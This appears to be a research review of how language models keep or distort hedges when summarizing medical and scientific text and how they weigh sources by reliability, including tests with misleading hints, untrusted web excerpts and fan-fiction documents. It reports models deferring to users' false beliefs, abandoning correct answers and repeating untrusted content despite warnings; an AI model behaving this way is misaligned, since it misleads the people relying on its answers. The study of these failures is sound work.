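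| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 37.8% | 47.7% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 44.4% | 56.2% | 37.9% | 29.3% |

With the plain prompt, the models' outputs also mentioned only between 33% and 55% of the conditions. A low target retained rate isn't necessarily a fault, because summarizing involves leaving out minor conditions. But if a summary leaves out a possible embolism, the doctor reading it misses the warning, just as they would if the summary garbled it.

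These results are worrying, but they do not show that about 40% of possible diagnoses become facts. More than a third of the pairs (3,233) are plain denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which express no doubt, and the published rates do not separate them from the hedged pairs. Two reviewers checked 891 pairs and judged the extraction correct in 82% on average. The four outcome rates add up to only 84% to 93% of the retained conditions, and the rest are unexplained. The paper explains how the researchers searched for conditions in the outputs but not how they recognized the hedges around them. If they looked for the same clinical phrases as in the sources, they could have missed everyday ones such as "the doctors aren't sure", which would make the patient versions look worse than they were.

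BERTScore, a common automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, would not have revealed the problem. It was between 82% and 87% in every setting, including those in which most of the retained conditions had lost their original level of certainty.

### Recognizing a hedge and failing to keep it

The same benchmark also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could recognize the five levels of certainty. The model received definitions of the levels and 500 short snippets, 100 from each level, and had to classify the certainty of the condition named in each snippet. It was right 78.4% of the time, against 20% for guessing. It was best at recognizing that a condition was absent and worst at "possible", which it tended to confuse with neighboring levels. It correctly ordered two snippets by certainty in 86% of cases, but put five in exactly the right order only 48% of the time.

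With the plain prompt, the same model preserved 45.6% of the levels in summaries and 39.0% in patient versions. The researchers conclude that the main limit is whether the model prioritizes keeping the uncertainty while making a text short and fluent, rather than whether it recognizes the uncertainty. This is plausible, but the 33-point gap between recognition (78.4%) and preservation in summaries (45.6%) is not a reliable measure of it, because the recognition test used short snippets instead of whole documents, gave each level equal weight, and told the model exactly what to look for.

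The guarded prompt is better evidence, because the documents and the model stay the same and only the instructions change. With this prompt, Gemini's retention of hedges in summaries rose from 45.6% to 62.5%, so it must have been able to preserve many hedges that it had dropped before. But the prompt also asked for the original "level of detail", and the share of conditions that Gemini mentioned rose from 50% to 62%. Some of the extra hedges may therefore have survived because the model copied more of the source.

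### When the hedge survives but the claim grows

A summary can keep every hedge and still claim more than its source by applying a finding to more people or situations. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured this kind of overstatement. It did not measure lost hedges, and its rates are not comparable with those for certainty distortion, although it is often cited as evidence that chatbots exaggerate science.

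The researchers looked for three kinds of change. A finding about a specified group may become a general statement, as when "most patients in the trial improved" becomes "patients improve". A result reported in the past tense may be restated in the present tense. Utrecht University's press release about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, gives the example of a treatment that "was effective in this study" becoming one that "is effective". A description may also become a recommendation.

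In one example from Peters and Chin-Yee, an abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain type of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The added "suggest" makes the summary sound more cautious, but the change from past to present tense broadens the claim. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broadened claims often contained words such as "suggests" and "may", so a test that only looked for hedges would have passed many of them.

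The study covered 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of the three kinds. With a simple prompt, the number rose to 40 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries, 46 in DeepSeek's, 65 in ChatGPT-4o's and 89 in Llama 3.3 70B's. In the statistical analysis, summaries by six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the abstracts to contain broad conclusions, but this was not true of those by any Claude model, which did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

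The study also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Utrecht University overstates this result as "nearly five times as likely", because an odds ratio is larger than a ratio of frequencies when the event is common. For example, ChatGPT-4o produced 65 broad conclusions and the abstracts contained 20, which is 3.25 times as many, but the odds ratio is 7.4.

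Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that these baselines are unfair, or at least that they can't show that the models made errors. Abstracts in elite medical journals are among the most restrained texts that scientists write, and *NEJM Journal Watch* is written for clinicians. Scientists themselves go well beyond their abstracts when they discuss what their results mean, and people who ask for a summary often want some of that interpretation. On this view, the models were writing in a less cautious genre, and the study counted every resulting difference as a mistake.

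Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were true or well supported, so their results don't show how often a reader would end up with a false belief. The objection is correct on that point, but it doesn't account for the comparison with human summaries. The experts summarized the same articles in a short space, and their conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles, so a writer can summarize a study without widening its claims. Peters and Chin-Yee note that university press offices might widen claims more than these experts did, so the ratio of 4.85 compares models with one careful group of writers, not with people in general.

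Whether a widened claim misleads also depends on how people read it. *Generics in science communication* (2026) examines how laypeople, scientists and models interpret unquantified claims such as "the drug reduces pain". It warns that chatbots may summarize findings more broadly than the scientists who produced them would accept. It also reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its interpretations by citing related findings or scientific consensus, and in such cases a broad reading may be appropriate.

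The models in the study date from early 2025 or before. Grawitch later tried the same prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broad claims did not reliably appear. This test covered only one article, but it is a reason not to assume the study's rates still hold for newer models.

### Why results differ by task

Rewriting in news style preserved certainty least well of all the tasks. Belem and colleagues read the outputs and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted the conventions of science journalism, with openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "We find" and verbs, and it changed certainty less often. Asking a model to write for a newspaper may therefore make it sound more certain, even though the request doesn't mention certainty.

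Models changed the stated uncertainty more in scientific sentences than in X-ray sentences, perhaps because scientific sentences make general claims. A model may have been trained on many similar claims and fall back on their familiar, firmer wording, but it has no earlier information about one patient's lungs. Radiology also has established conventions for expressing degrees of doubt, which a model could have learned. Belem and colleagues did not establish which explanation is right, though they found no meaningful correlation between the changes in uncertainty and the models' own beliefs about the claims.

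The clinical results seem to conflict on whether writing for patients is especially risky. In *Possible or Definite?*, patient versions preserved fewer levels of certainty than summaries for clinicians did. But four of the five models Belem and colleagues tested distorted X-ray sentences less when simplifying than when paraphrasing. The prompts probably account for some of this. The simplification prompt included instructions to "preserve all clinical information" and not to add interpretations, while the paraphrasing prompt contained only a request for a one-sentence paraphrase. Simplifying text therefore need not remove hedges if the model is instructed to keep the content.

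Results for whole documents differ more. When Belem and colleagues had models rewrite the findings sections of X-ray reports, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of the sentences they compared. In *Possible or Definite?*, about 40% of retained conditions became definite statements. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Most sentences in an X-ray report are confident descriptions, such as "The right lung is clear", which lowers the rate per sentence. *Possible or Definite?* counted only conditions that came with a cue, in documents its researchers had chosen for their variety of cues. Neither figure is the chance that a hedge on a diagnosis disappears. The low figure is also provisional, because the judge for whole documents lacked a proper check against human ratings.

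The same method gave higher rates for research abstracts. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of claims, and it increased 3 to 11 times as often as it decreased. The models in this test either rephrased the abstract or reduced it to a single sentence, and a single sentence leaves little space for qualifications.

### Asking for certainty to be preserved

If models can recognize the hedges they drop, asking them to keep hedges might help. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts for scientific text, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites.

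The instructions about meaning and hallucination reduced changes in both directions, but the rewrites still tended to be more certain than their sources. Only the explicit instruction about certainty removed most of this tendency, making increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. Even then, around 40% of the rewrites differed from their source in certainty. The average change doesn't show this because increases and decreases offset each other, but an overcautious sentence elsewhere doesn't help someone who reads an overconfident one. Some of that 40% must be noise from the judge, so the true share is probably lower.

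Asking for accuracy in general terms can make broad conclusions more likely. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to "introduce any inaccuracies", the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.90 times as high as with the simple prompt. The number of broad conclusions in summaries of the 100 medical abstracts rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The prompt's failure to mention scope may matter more. Changing "was" to "is" introduces no obvious inaccuracy, so a model could widen a claim this way without clearly breaking the instruction.

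No simple technical setting fixes both problems either. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that certainty distortion was more common at a temperature of 0 than at their usual setting, mostly because inflation increased. The studies used different models and tasks, but lowering the temperature to keep a summary's scope narrow could make its claims firmer.

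### Hedging too much

Added doubt, the opposite error, can also do harm. A patient with a definite fracture might put off treatment after reading that a scan "may" show one. *Possible or Definite?* could detect little of this error because its five certainty levels include "certain absent" but not "certain present", which leaves out hedges added to definite diagnoses. This may explain why it found added doubt in only 1.3% to 2.2% of retained conditions. Belem and colleagues included confident sentences and found that the error was common. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 46.1% of its science news rewrites but raised it in only 15.1%, so it weakened about twice as many findings as it strengthened. On X-ray paraphrases, the same model changed the certainty in 19.0% and raised it in 16.2%. Training it to be more cautious everywhere might therefore improve its medical paraphrases but make its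 science news worse.

Softening a claim is sometimes justified. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) separates ordinary caution from defensive writing by comparing each softened claim with the source, to see whether the original was supported, overstated or a matter of interpretation. Softening an overstated claim may help a user who wants the model's judgement, but a paraphrase that does this still distorts the source.

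Clinicians who edit AI-drafted medical notes both add and remove hedging. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares final notes with drafts by software that listens to consultations. Among the sections in which clinicians replaced text, 4,803 gained hedging where there had been none and 3,135 lost all the hedging they had. This is consistent with drafts being too certain more often than too tentative. But clinicians may also have been adding what they knew about the patient, and the counts don't distinguish doubts that the software had left out from new ones.

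## Do models weigh a claim by the reliability of its source?

When a model answers a question instead of summarizing a text, it has to weigh what a source says against its own answer. Models usually change their answers more when the prompt describes the source as better. But when the prompt gives the source's accuracy as a number, small models change their answers by the wrong amount, and sometimes in the wrong direction. In the largest test so far, a news site's reliability made almost no difference to any of the 13 models when the prompt gave only the site's name.

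### How far a source should move an answer

Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and a source picks B. The source is right with probability r, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. If B is correct, the source picks it with probability r. If another option is correct, the source picks B with probability (1−r)/3. By Bayes' rule, the source's choice multiplies the odds of B by the ratio of these two probabilities, 3r/(1−r), which adds log(3r/(1−r)) to the log-odds of B.

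If the model gave B a probability of 30% beforehand, the odds were 3 to 7. A source that is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds by 7, making them 3 to 1, or 75%. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than picking at random, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 30%. A source that is right only 10% of the time does worse than random, so its choice of B divides the odds by 3 and lowers the probability to 12.5%.

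The formula does not include the model's prior. A source that is right 70% of the time adds log 7, about 1.9, to the log-odds of its answer, whether the model initially gave that answer a probability of 30% or 90%. Starting from 90%, the probability rises only to 98%.

The formula depends on which wrong answers the source gives. If a source nearly always picks the same tempting option when it is wrong, its choice of that option is weak evidence that it is correct. The formula also assumes that the source and the model do not make the same mistakes.

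### Small models and stated reliability

Guo and colleagues ran almost exactly this test on two small open models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. They took 200 questions per model from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and picked one option for each question regardless of whether it was correct. They told the model that an independent predictor had chosen this option, how accurate the predictor was, and that its wrong answers were random picks among the three incorrect options. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and the researchers ran each prompt 200 times to measure how often the model chose the option. The table gives the average change in the option's log-odds compared with a prompt without the prediction.

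| Stated reliability | Shift under Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.41 | +2.10 |

The shift should grow by 5.89 as the stated reliability rises from 5% to 95%, but it grew by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models also moved toward the predictor's choice at every stated reliability, even when the prompt said that the predictor was never right. Qwen picked the predictor's option in 49% of runs without a prediction and in 79% of runs with a prediction and a stated accuracy of 0%, which should have ruled that option out. In the earlier example, the average shifts at 25% reliability would raise option B from 30% to 86% in Qwen and to 68% in Gemma, even though a source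 with that reliability is only guessing.

Qwen shifts by almost exactly the right amount for a 95% source, but it shifts a long way for nearly any source. Testing only highly accurate sources would therefore have wrongly suggested that Qwen weighs evidence very well. Gemma shifts too much for a 50% source and too little for a 75% source.

Both models could move away from an option. When a prompt said that a professor thinks the answer is not X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and by 1.5 in Gemma. So the models seem not to have inferred that a source which is nearly always wrong has probably picked a wrong answer. The presence of a candidate answer in the prompt may also affect them more than the number beside it. Their response to very low numbers was erratic, and both moved further for a source with 1% reliability than for one with 5%.

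### A professor, a friend and a dog

Few real sources come with an accuracy figure. In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues instead told the models who made the claim. They added "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" to 800 questions per model, then replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog". They also tested a third small model, SmolLM3 3B.

The professor had the most influence, but the dog had about as much as the friend. In Qwen, the average shift was 3.86 for the professor and 2.40 for the dog, and in Gemma it was 3.42 and 2.08. By the formula above, Qwen's response to the dog would be appropriate for a source that is right 79% of the time, and Gemma's for one that is right 73% of the time.

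The shifts were closer to the Bayesian ideal in pattern than in size. Averaged over questions, a hint raised an option's log-odds by about the same amount whether the model had initially given that option 10% or 90%, as evidence of a fixed strength should.

But individual questions varied widely around that average, and much of the variation was the same for every source. The dog tended to be persuasive on the same questions as the friend, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the three models. Guo and colleagues therefore describe the shift as a sum, α + η, where α depends only on the source and η only on the question and the suggested option. Estimating η from a model's responses to two of the sources reduced the error in predicting its response to the third to between a quarter and about a third of the error with α alone. Some variation would be justified for a professor, who may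 well know more about some questions than others, but a dog has no such differences in knowledge to justify it.

Warnings reduced the influence of hints but did not eliminate it. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" should count against the suggested option, yet it raised the option's log-odds by about 0.44 in both models. The researchers also put the professor's and the dog's hints inside a mock page from a question-and-answer site, which increased the dog's effect on Gemma's log-odds from 1.9 to 3.2. They then added a warning that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on the suggested answer. This reduced the shifts by 1.0 to 2.0, leaving them between 1.0 and 2.1. Nearly all of the suggested answers in this test were wrong, so a model would have lost very little by following the warning.

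All three models have two to four billion parameters and are much weaker than the ones most people use. Guo and colleagues chose them because the method needs hundreds of runs per question, and they do not settle whether large models follow the same pattern.

### Frontier models and trusted sources

Larger models have responded to descriptions of a source for some time. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o passages that contained the correct answers to science questions. Some passages cited an authoritative source, and others cited an anonymous post or a private individual. Both models stated higher confidence when the source was authoritative, though their accuracy did not always improve.

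In another of their tests, the passages gave the right answer but supported it only with guesswork or vague memories. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73% without a passage to 88% with one, while its stated confidence fell from 92.5% to 90.2%. The model adopted many of the answers without claiming to be any surer of them. This is arguably a good way to treat a guess when nothing better is available, but the caution would not be visible from the answers alone.

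Shapira and colleagues tested four frontier models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took questions that a model had answered correctly from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. To make the endorsement tempting, they used the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, found most plausible. They attributed it to one of six kinds of source:

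- the user
- somebody the user had asked
- an individual expert
- a textbook or other reference work
- several independent sources that agreed
- a lookup tool that the model itself called

Credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did. The user had somewhat more influence than a third party with no credentials. The lookup tool was especially persuasive, but a user's report that a tool had returned the answer swayed most of the models nearly as much. A careful model should probably give such a report less weight than most of these models did, because a user can misreport or invent a tool result.

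Other prompts gave the source's accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, and the models adopted its answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. That change is in the right direction, but adoption rates cannot show whether it is the right size. Gemma also chose the predictor's answer in 75% of runs when the predictor's stated reliability was 95%, compared with 71% when it was 5%, but it was badly miscalibrated throughout. Adoption rates also miss changes in a model's probabilities that don't change its answer. For example, a model may raise the probability of an option from 5% to 45% and still give the same answer as before.

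The right amount of deference is harder to calculate for these prompts because they did not specify how the source's errors are distributed. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so the 3 in the formula becomes a 9. If the errors fall evenly on the nine wrong options, a 20% source is twice as accurate as random guessing, and an answer's odds of being correct are multiplied by 2.25 when the source picks it. But if half of the errors fall on the most tempting wrong option, that option's odds are halved when the source picks it. Some deference to the 20% source may therefore be right or wrong, depending on an assumption about its errors that the prompts left to the models.

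A model should sometimes keep its own answer even when a very reliable source disagrees. If a source is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over nine wrong answers, its claim should multiply the odds of that answer by 81. A model that was 99% sure of its own answer and gave the source's answer the remaining 1% should then raise the source's answer to 45%, which leaves its own answer more likely at 55%.

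### Models that resist users also resist good sources

Shapira and colleagues also tested prompts in which the user and another source, such as a professor, backed different wrong answers. When the models changed their answer, they more often switched to the one backed by the source that seemed more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin.

The user's false belief also had about the same effect in a version of the prompt where only an independent grader, not the user, would read the answer. The models passed separate checks that they understood who would see what. This makes it hard to explain their deference as an attempt to please the user. Shapira and colleagues see it instead as part of a general tendency to update on whatever the prompt contains.

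This tendency is much stronger in some models than in others. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trusted source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. The model had initially answered half of these questions wrongly, and for those the suggestion was the correct answer.

The averages limit how well either model could have told good suggestions from bad ones. If the two halves counted equally, Sonnet 5 must have given up at least 96% of its correct answers when a trusted source endorsed a wrong one, and Opus 5 could have accepted at most 54% of the trusted source's corrections, even if it never accepted a false suggestion.

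Sonnet 5's deference to textbooks and experts is defensible, since they are usually right, but its deference to a user who gives no reasons is much harder to defend. Opus 5 looks more robust, but its adoption rate rose by only six points for sources that deserved far more trust. A benchmark that measured only sycophancy, the tendency to defer too much to the user, would rank Opus 5 well above Sonnet 5, partly because Opus 5 ignores good evidence.

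Some models may hold their initial answers more firmly than others, which would make them resist every source alike. To control for this, Shapira and colleagues compared each model with itself under different instructions, using system prompts that warned against deferring to the user and did not mention other sources. The prompts reduced deference to both the user and trusted sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). They found similar evidence when they removed some of a model's weights.

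*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compares a model's confidence after receiving advice with that of an ideal Bayesian observer who knows how accurate the advice is. The model came closer to the ideal when the advice agreed with its first answer than when it disagreed. If other models share this asymmetry, Shapira and colleagues' first experiments would not show how the models they tested treat a source that agrees with them, because every suggestion in those experiments opposed a correct answer.

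### When the model has to know the source's reputation

All of these prompts described the source. Real documents more often just name it, and readers are supposed to know which newspapers check their facts. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make this distinction, using the Learn2Discern benchmark with 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials. In a separate survey of 299 American chatbot users, most agreed that a model should update more for a more reliable source.

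The questions had numerical answers, such as Haiti's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. After the model answered, the researchers told it that a particular news site "said the answer is" some number, and asked for its answer again. The number was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. They used 132 real news sites, chosen so that reliability and popularity varied separately, and took the reliability scores from a composite of existing ratings.

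The main measure, source discernment, is the rank correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change in the model's answer. It would be 1 if more reliable sites always produced larger changes, and 0 if there was no relationship. Every model scored between 0.02 and 0.06. GPT-5, one of the newest models tested, scored 0.03, below GPT-4o's 0.06.

Newer and larger models did get better at moving further toward a claim when it was closer to the truth than their own first answer. The correlation for this was −0.04 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.22 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also kept 92% of its correct answers when shown a false claim, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newer models seem better at judging whether a number is plausible, but no better at using the name of the site that published it.

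Source discernment has a weakness because the answers come in different units. A slight revision to a figure in the millions counts as a bigger change than a complete reversal about a single-digit number, regardless of the source. A second measure avoids this by comparing trials with the same question and claim but different named sites. The models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

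This measure counts a tie as half a win, which pulls the score toward 50%, and the models left their answer unchanged in about 48% of trials. But even if half of the comparisons were ties, a score of 52% would mean that the more reliable site won only 54% of the rest. It therefore seems safe to conclude that these models hardly used the site's reliability.

Popularity had a slightly larger effect than reliability, with overall correlations of 0.07 and 0.03 respectively. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. This is plausible, but both correlations are so small that the models barely responded to the site's name.

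A model might reasonably discount a user's report of what a website said as hearsay, whichever site the user names. To test for this, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini two other versions of the prompt. One said the model had searched the web and verified that the site made the claim, and the other presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04.

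### Misjudging a source and failing to apply the judgement

A model could fail this test because it does not know which sites are reliable, or because it knows but does not use that knowledge. To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and told them to update more for more reliable sources. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the sites' reliability scores, so the models knew moderately well which sites to trust. The changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.089 with the reliability scores. The researchers conclude that both failures contribute.

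The figure of 0.46 probably overstates how much the models weigh a claim by its source. The prompt told them to act on their ratings, so the figure does not show that they would do so unasked. They also saw the claim before they rated the site. A model that found the number absurd might have rated the site low for that reason and then rejected the number, which would look like a judgement about the source. If the ratings had depended only on the site, the correlation between the changes and the reliability scores should have been very roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19. The actual correlation was less than half that.

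Asking models to rate the source improved source discernment, as did giving them a procedure for Bayesian updating. But the Bayesian prompt also made them change their answers too much and abandon more of their correct ones. Asking a model first whether its original answer was right helped it keep correct answers, and asking it to think step by step improved two measures of sensitivity to the truth. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding such instructions to RAG systems because they require few resources. They are worth trying, but source discernment was only 0.089 when models were asked to rate the source, so most of the problem remains.

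These results seem to conflict with those of Shapira and colleagues, whose models responded strongly to the kind of source. The obvious difference is that the phrase "a peer-reviewed reference" directly indicates reliability, while a model can use the name of a news site only if it recalls the site's record and applies it. Their study also had a greater contrast between sources, since a textbook and a friend differ more than two news sites do. A news site's general reputation may also be a poor guide to the accuracy of a claim about a teacher-to-pupil ratio from 1984. The two studies have no models in common, and the newest ones in Learn2Discern are at least a year old, so some of the difference may be due to progress in models.

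If recall is a large part of the problem, a developer who has reliability scores for websites could put them in the prompt, and frontier models would then probably give more weight to claims from the more reliable sites. Guo and colleagues' results are a reason to check the size of this effect before relying on it, especially for sites with low scores, where a small model may become more confident in a doubtful claim.

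### How firmly a model holds what it was told

A model's answer immediately after reading a source may not show the source's full effect. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a belief's content, which is what it currently predicts, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. If two people start with no idea of a coin's bias, and one sees one head in two tosses while the other sees 20 in 40, both should give heads a 50% chance. After one more head, the first person should say 60% and the second 51%.

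Li and colleagues gave models a source's estimate of the probability that a coin would land heads, and told them that the source's earlier forecasts had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time. They recorded the model's estimate, showed it sixteen new tosses, and recorded its estimate again. For comparison, they calculated the estimates of a Bayesian observer who assumes that the source is right at its stated accuracy rate and otherwise uninformative. If the source says 75%, this observer starts at 74% for the reliable source and 64% for the unreliable one. If only four of the sixteen tosses come up heads, the observer should abandon the report in both cases and say about 28%.

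Of six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3 32B both gave the unreliable report less weight from the start and reduced that weight more after the sixteen tosses. Its initial estimate rose by 8.2 points when the unreliable source's figure rose by 10, and by 9.9 points when the reliable source's figure did. A Bayesian estimate would rise by 5.5 and 9.5 points, so even this model discounted the unreliable report too little. After the tosses, the unreliable report retained 45% of its influence and the reliable one 83%. Llama 3.1 8B neither discounted the unreliable report at the start nor abandoned it after the tosses.

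At first, Qwen3 8B gave the reliable and unreliable reports equal weight. After the tosses, it retained 77% of the reliable report's influence but only 30% of the unreliable one's. An experimenter who looked only at the first estimate would have concluded that the model ignored the stated reliability.

A model's measured trust in a source also depended on how the question was worded. The researchers usually asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, but they also tried asking for the probability of heads on the next toss. A consistent reasoner would give equivalent answers to both. Qwen3 8B treated a source's report as worth 288 tosses under the first question and 10 under the second, and under the second it did discount the unreliable source immediately. Llama 3.1 8B never revised a report under the first question, but treated it as worth 54 tosses under the second.

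The amount of evidence also matters for stated reliability, because "right on 70% of past questions" means much less after ten questions than after a thousand. Li and colleagues tested whether models keep track of the amount of evidence behind a proportion, though they did not vary the length of a source's record. They presented 64 tosses either as a full list or as a summary of the counts. Both forms should count as 64 tosses of evidence, but across nine open models, the list counted as between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary as between 9 and 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

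Some of the latest commercial models do much better. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, although GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list. Three of the open models also improved greatly when they reasoned before answering, giving the same evidence a weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. In their reasoning, they listed the old counts, added the new ones and calculated the answer from the total.

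Writing out its reasoning does not ensure that a model weighs a claim by the reliability of its source. Guo and colleagues' models also reasoned before every answer, and they still shifted their answers toward those of a predictor that was never right. The coin task requires only counting and adding, while a model that reads "correct 5% of the time" has to work out that the source's choice of an answer is evidence against that answer.

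## Do labels and hedges on retrieved documents change answers and verdicts?

Labels on retrieved documents change models' answers, but usually not by much. When two documents disagree, most models lean toward the one from the more reputable source. When only a dubious document answers the question, most models repeat what it says, even if the prompt tells them to ignore such sources. Researchers know less about hedges, because hardly anyone has changed only the hedge on a retrieved passage and compared the answers.

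A RAG system usually gives the model several passages at once. A label may be a web address above one passage, and a hedge may be a single "reportedly" in the middle of another. To use either, the model has to connect it to the right claim and then compare that claim with the other passages.

### Ignoring a bad source and choosing a better one

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) checked whether models apply the simple rules that people rely on when they search the web, such as preferring an encyclopedia to an anonymous forum. The researchers invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could know anything about them. They had GPT-4o write documents about these inventions in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and an unattributed conspiratorial rant. They labelled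 every document with its supposed source, mixed in some irrelevant web pages, and told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

In the first task, only one document answered the question, and it came from 4chan, the fan fiction site or the rant. For example, a character in one story recalls reading that a disability institute has an annual budget of $9.5 billion. If the story is the only source, a model asked for the budget should reply that it doesn't know. In the second task, a reliable document also gave a slightly different figure, such as $11 billion in a *Britannica* article, and the model should choose that figure. In the third, the model wrote a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable document, and another model checked whether the summary contained facts from the unreliable one. The table shows how often four of the models failed when the unreliable document was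 fan fiction.

| Model | Only fan fiction has an answer | Fan fiction contradicts *Britannica* | Summary of fan fiction and *Britannica* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose *Britannica* over the story, so it could clearly use the difference in reliability to choose between answers. But when it had only the story, it almost always answered from it instead of abstaining. Some of these failures may be milder than they look, because the score counts only abstentions as successes. A reply such as "$9.5 billion, according to a fan fiction story" would presumably count as a failure, even though the user could see from it that the figure is unreliable.

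Gemini 2.5 Pro kept unreliable facts out of its summaries better than the other models did, but its written reasoning shows how some still got in. In one case, it wrote that fan fiction is "not a factual source" and that it would use the story only if another document supported it. No other document did, but it still wrote in the final summary that the agency "may administer grant programs" and named one that existed only in the story. The "may" kept some of the doubt, but a reader could not tell that the program came from fiction.

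The four models used facts from Reddit much more often, in 57% to 87% of the summaries. This failure is less serious because Ahdritz and Kleiman class Reddit as potentially trustworthy.

The marker in this test was only partly explicit, because the web address named the source but the model had to know the site's reputation. The style of the text also hinted at the source's reliability. The researchers never tested address and style separately, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models used the address at all. A second test suggests that style helped. Ahdritz and Kleiman took pairs of real news articles on the same topic, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted conflicting details, such as the color of Colin Powell's shirt. The two articles in a pair were usually similar in style. GPT-4o failed on 28.8% of these questions, compared with an average of 20.3%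 on the invented documents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate rose from 9.3% to 24.0%.

Gemini's figure needs a correction, though, because the scoring counts "I don't know" as a failure and Gemini gave that answer to 22% of the news questions. It must therefore rarely have chosen the wrong article. When asked to explain, it typically said that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, but it had not used that judgement to pick an answer.

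### Changing only the name of the source

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, put the facts into tables to remove differences in style. Each prompt contained two tables about the same fictional person, building or event, which differed in one detail, such as the person's nationality. The model had to say which detail was correct. The researchers first showed the tables without sources, then attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual or a social media user. They invented all the names, so a model could recognize the kind of source but could not recall a particular newspaper's record. The input therefore included the source label, and the model had to supply only a general idea of which kinds of source deserve trust.

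The study measures how far the attribution shifts the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives the first table's answer a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If that probability rises to 60% when the first table is attributed to a civil registry and the second to a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because models often favor whichever option comes first.

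In one study, all 13 open-weight models tested (3 to 72 billion parameters) favored a table with a source over one labelled "No source available". Eleven of them preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals as sources. All 13 also favored higher-circulation newspapers and social media accounts with more followers. Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar but much weaker preference for popular news sites.

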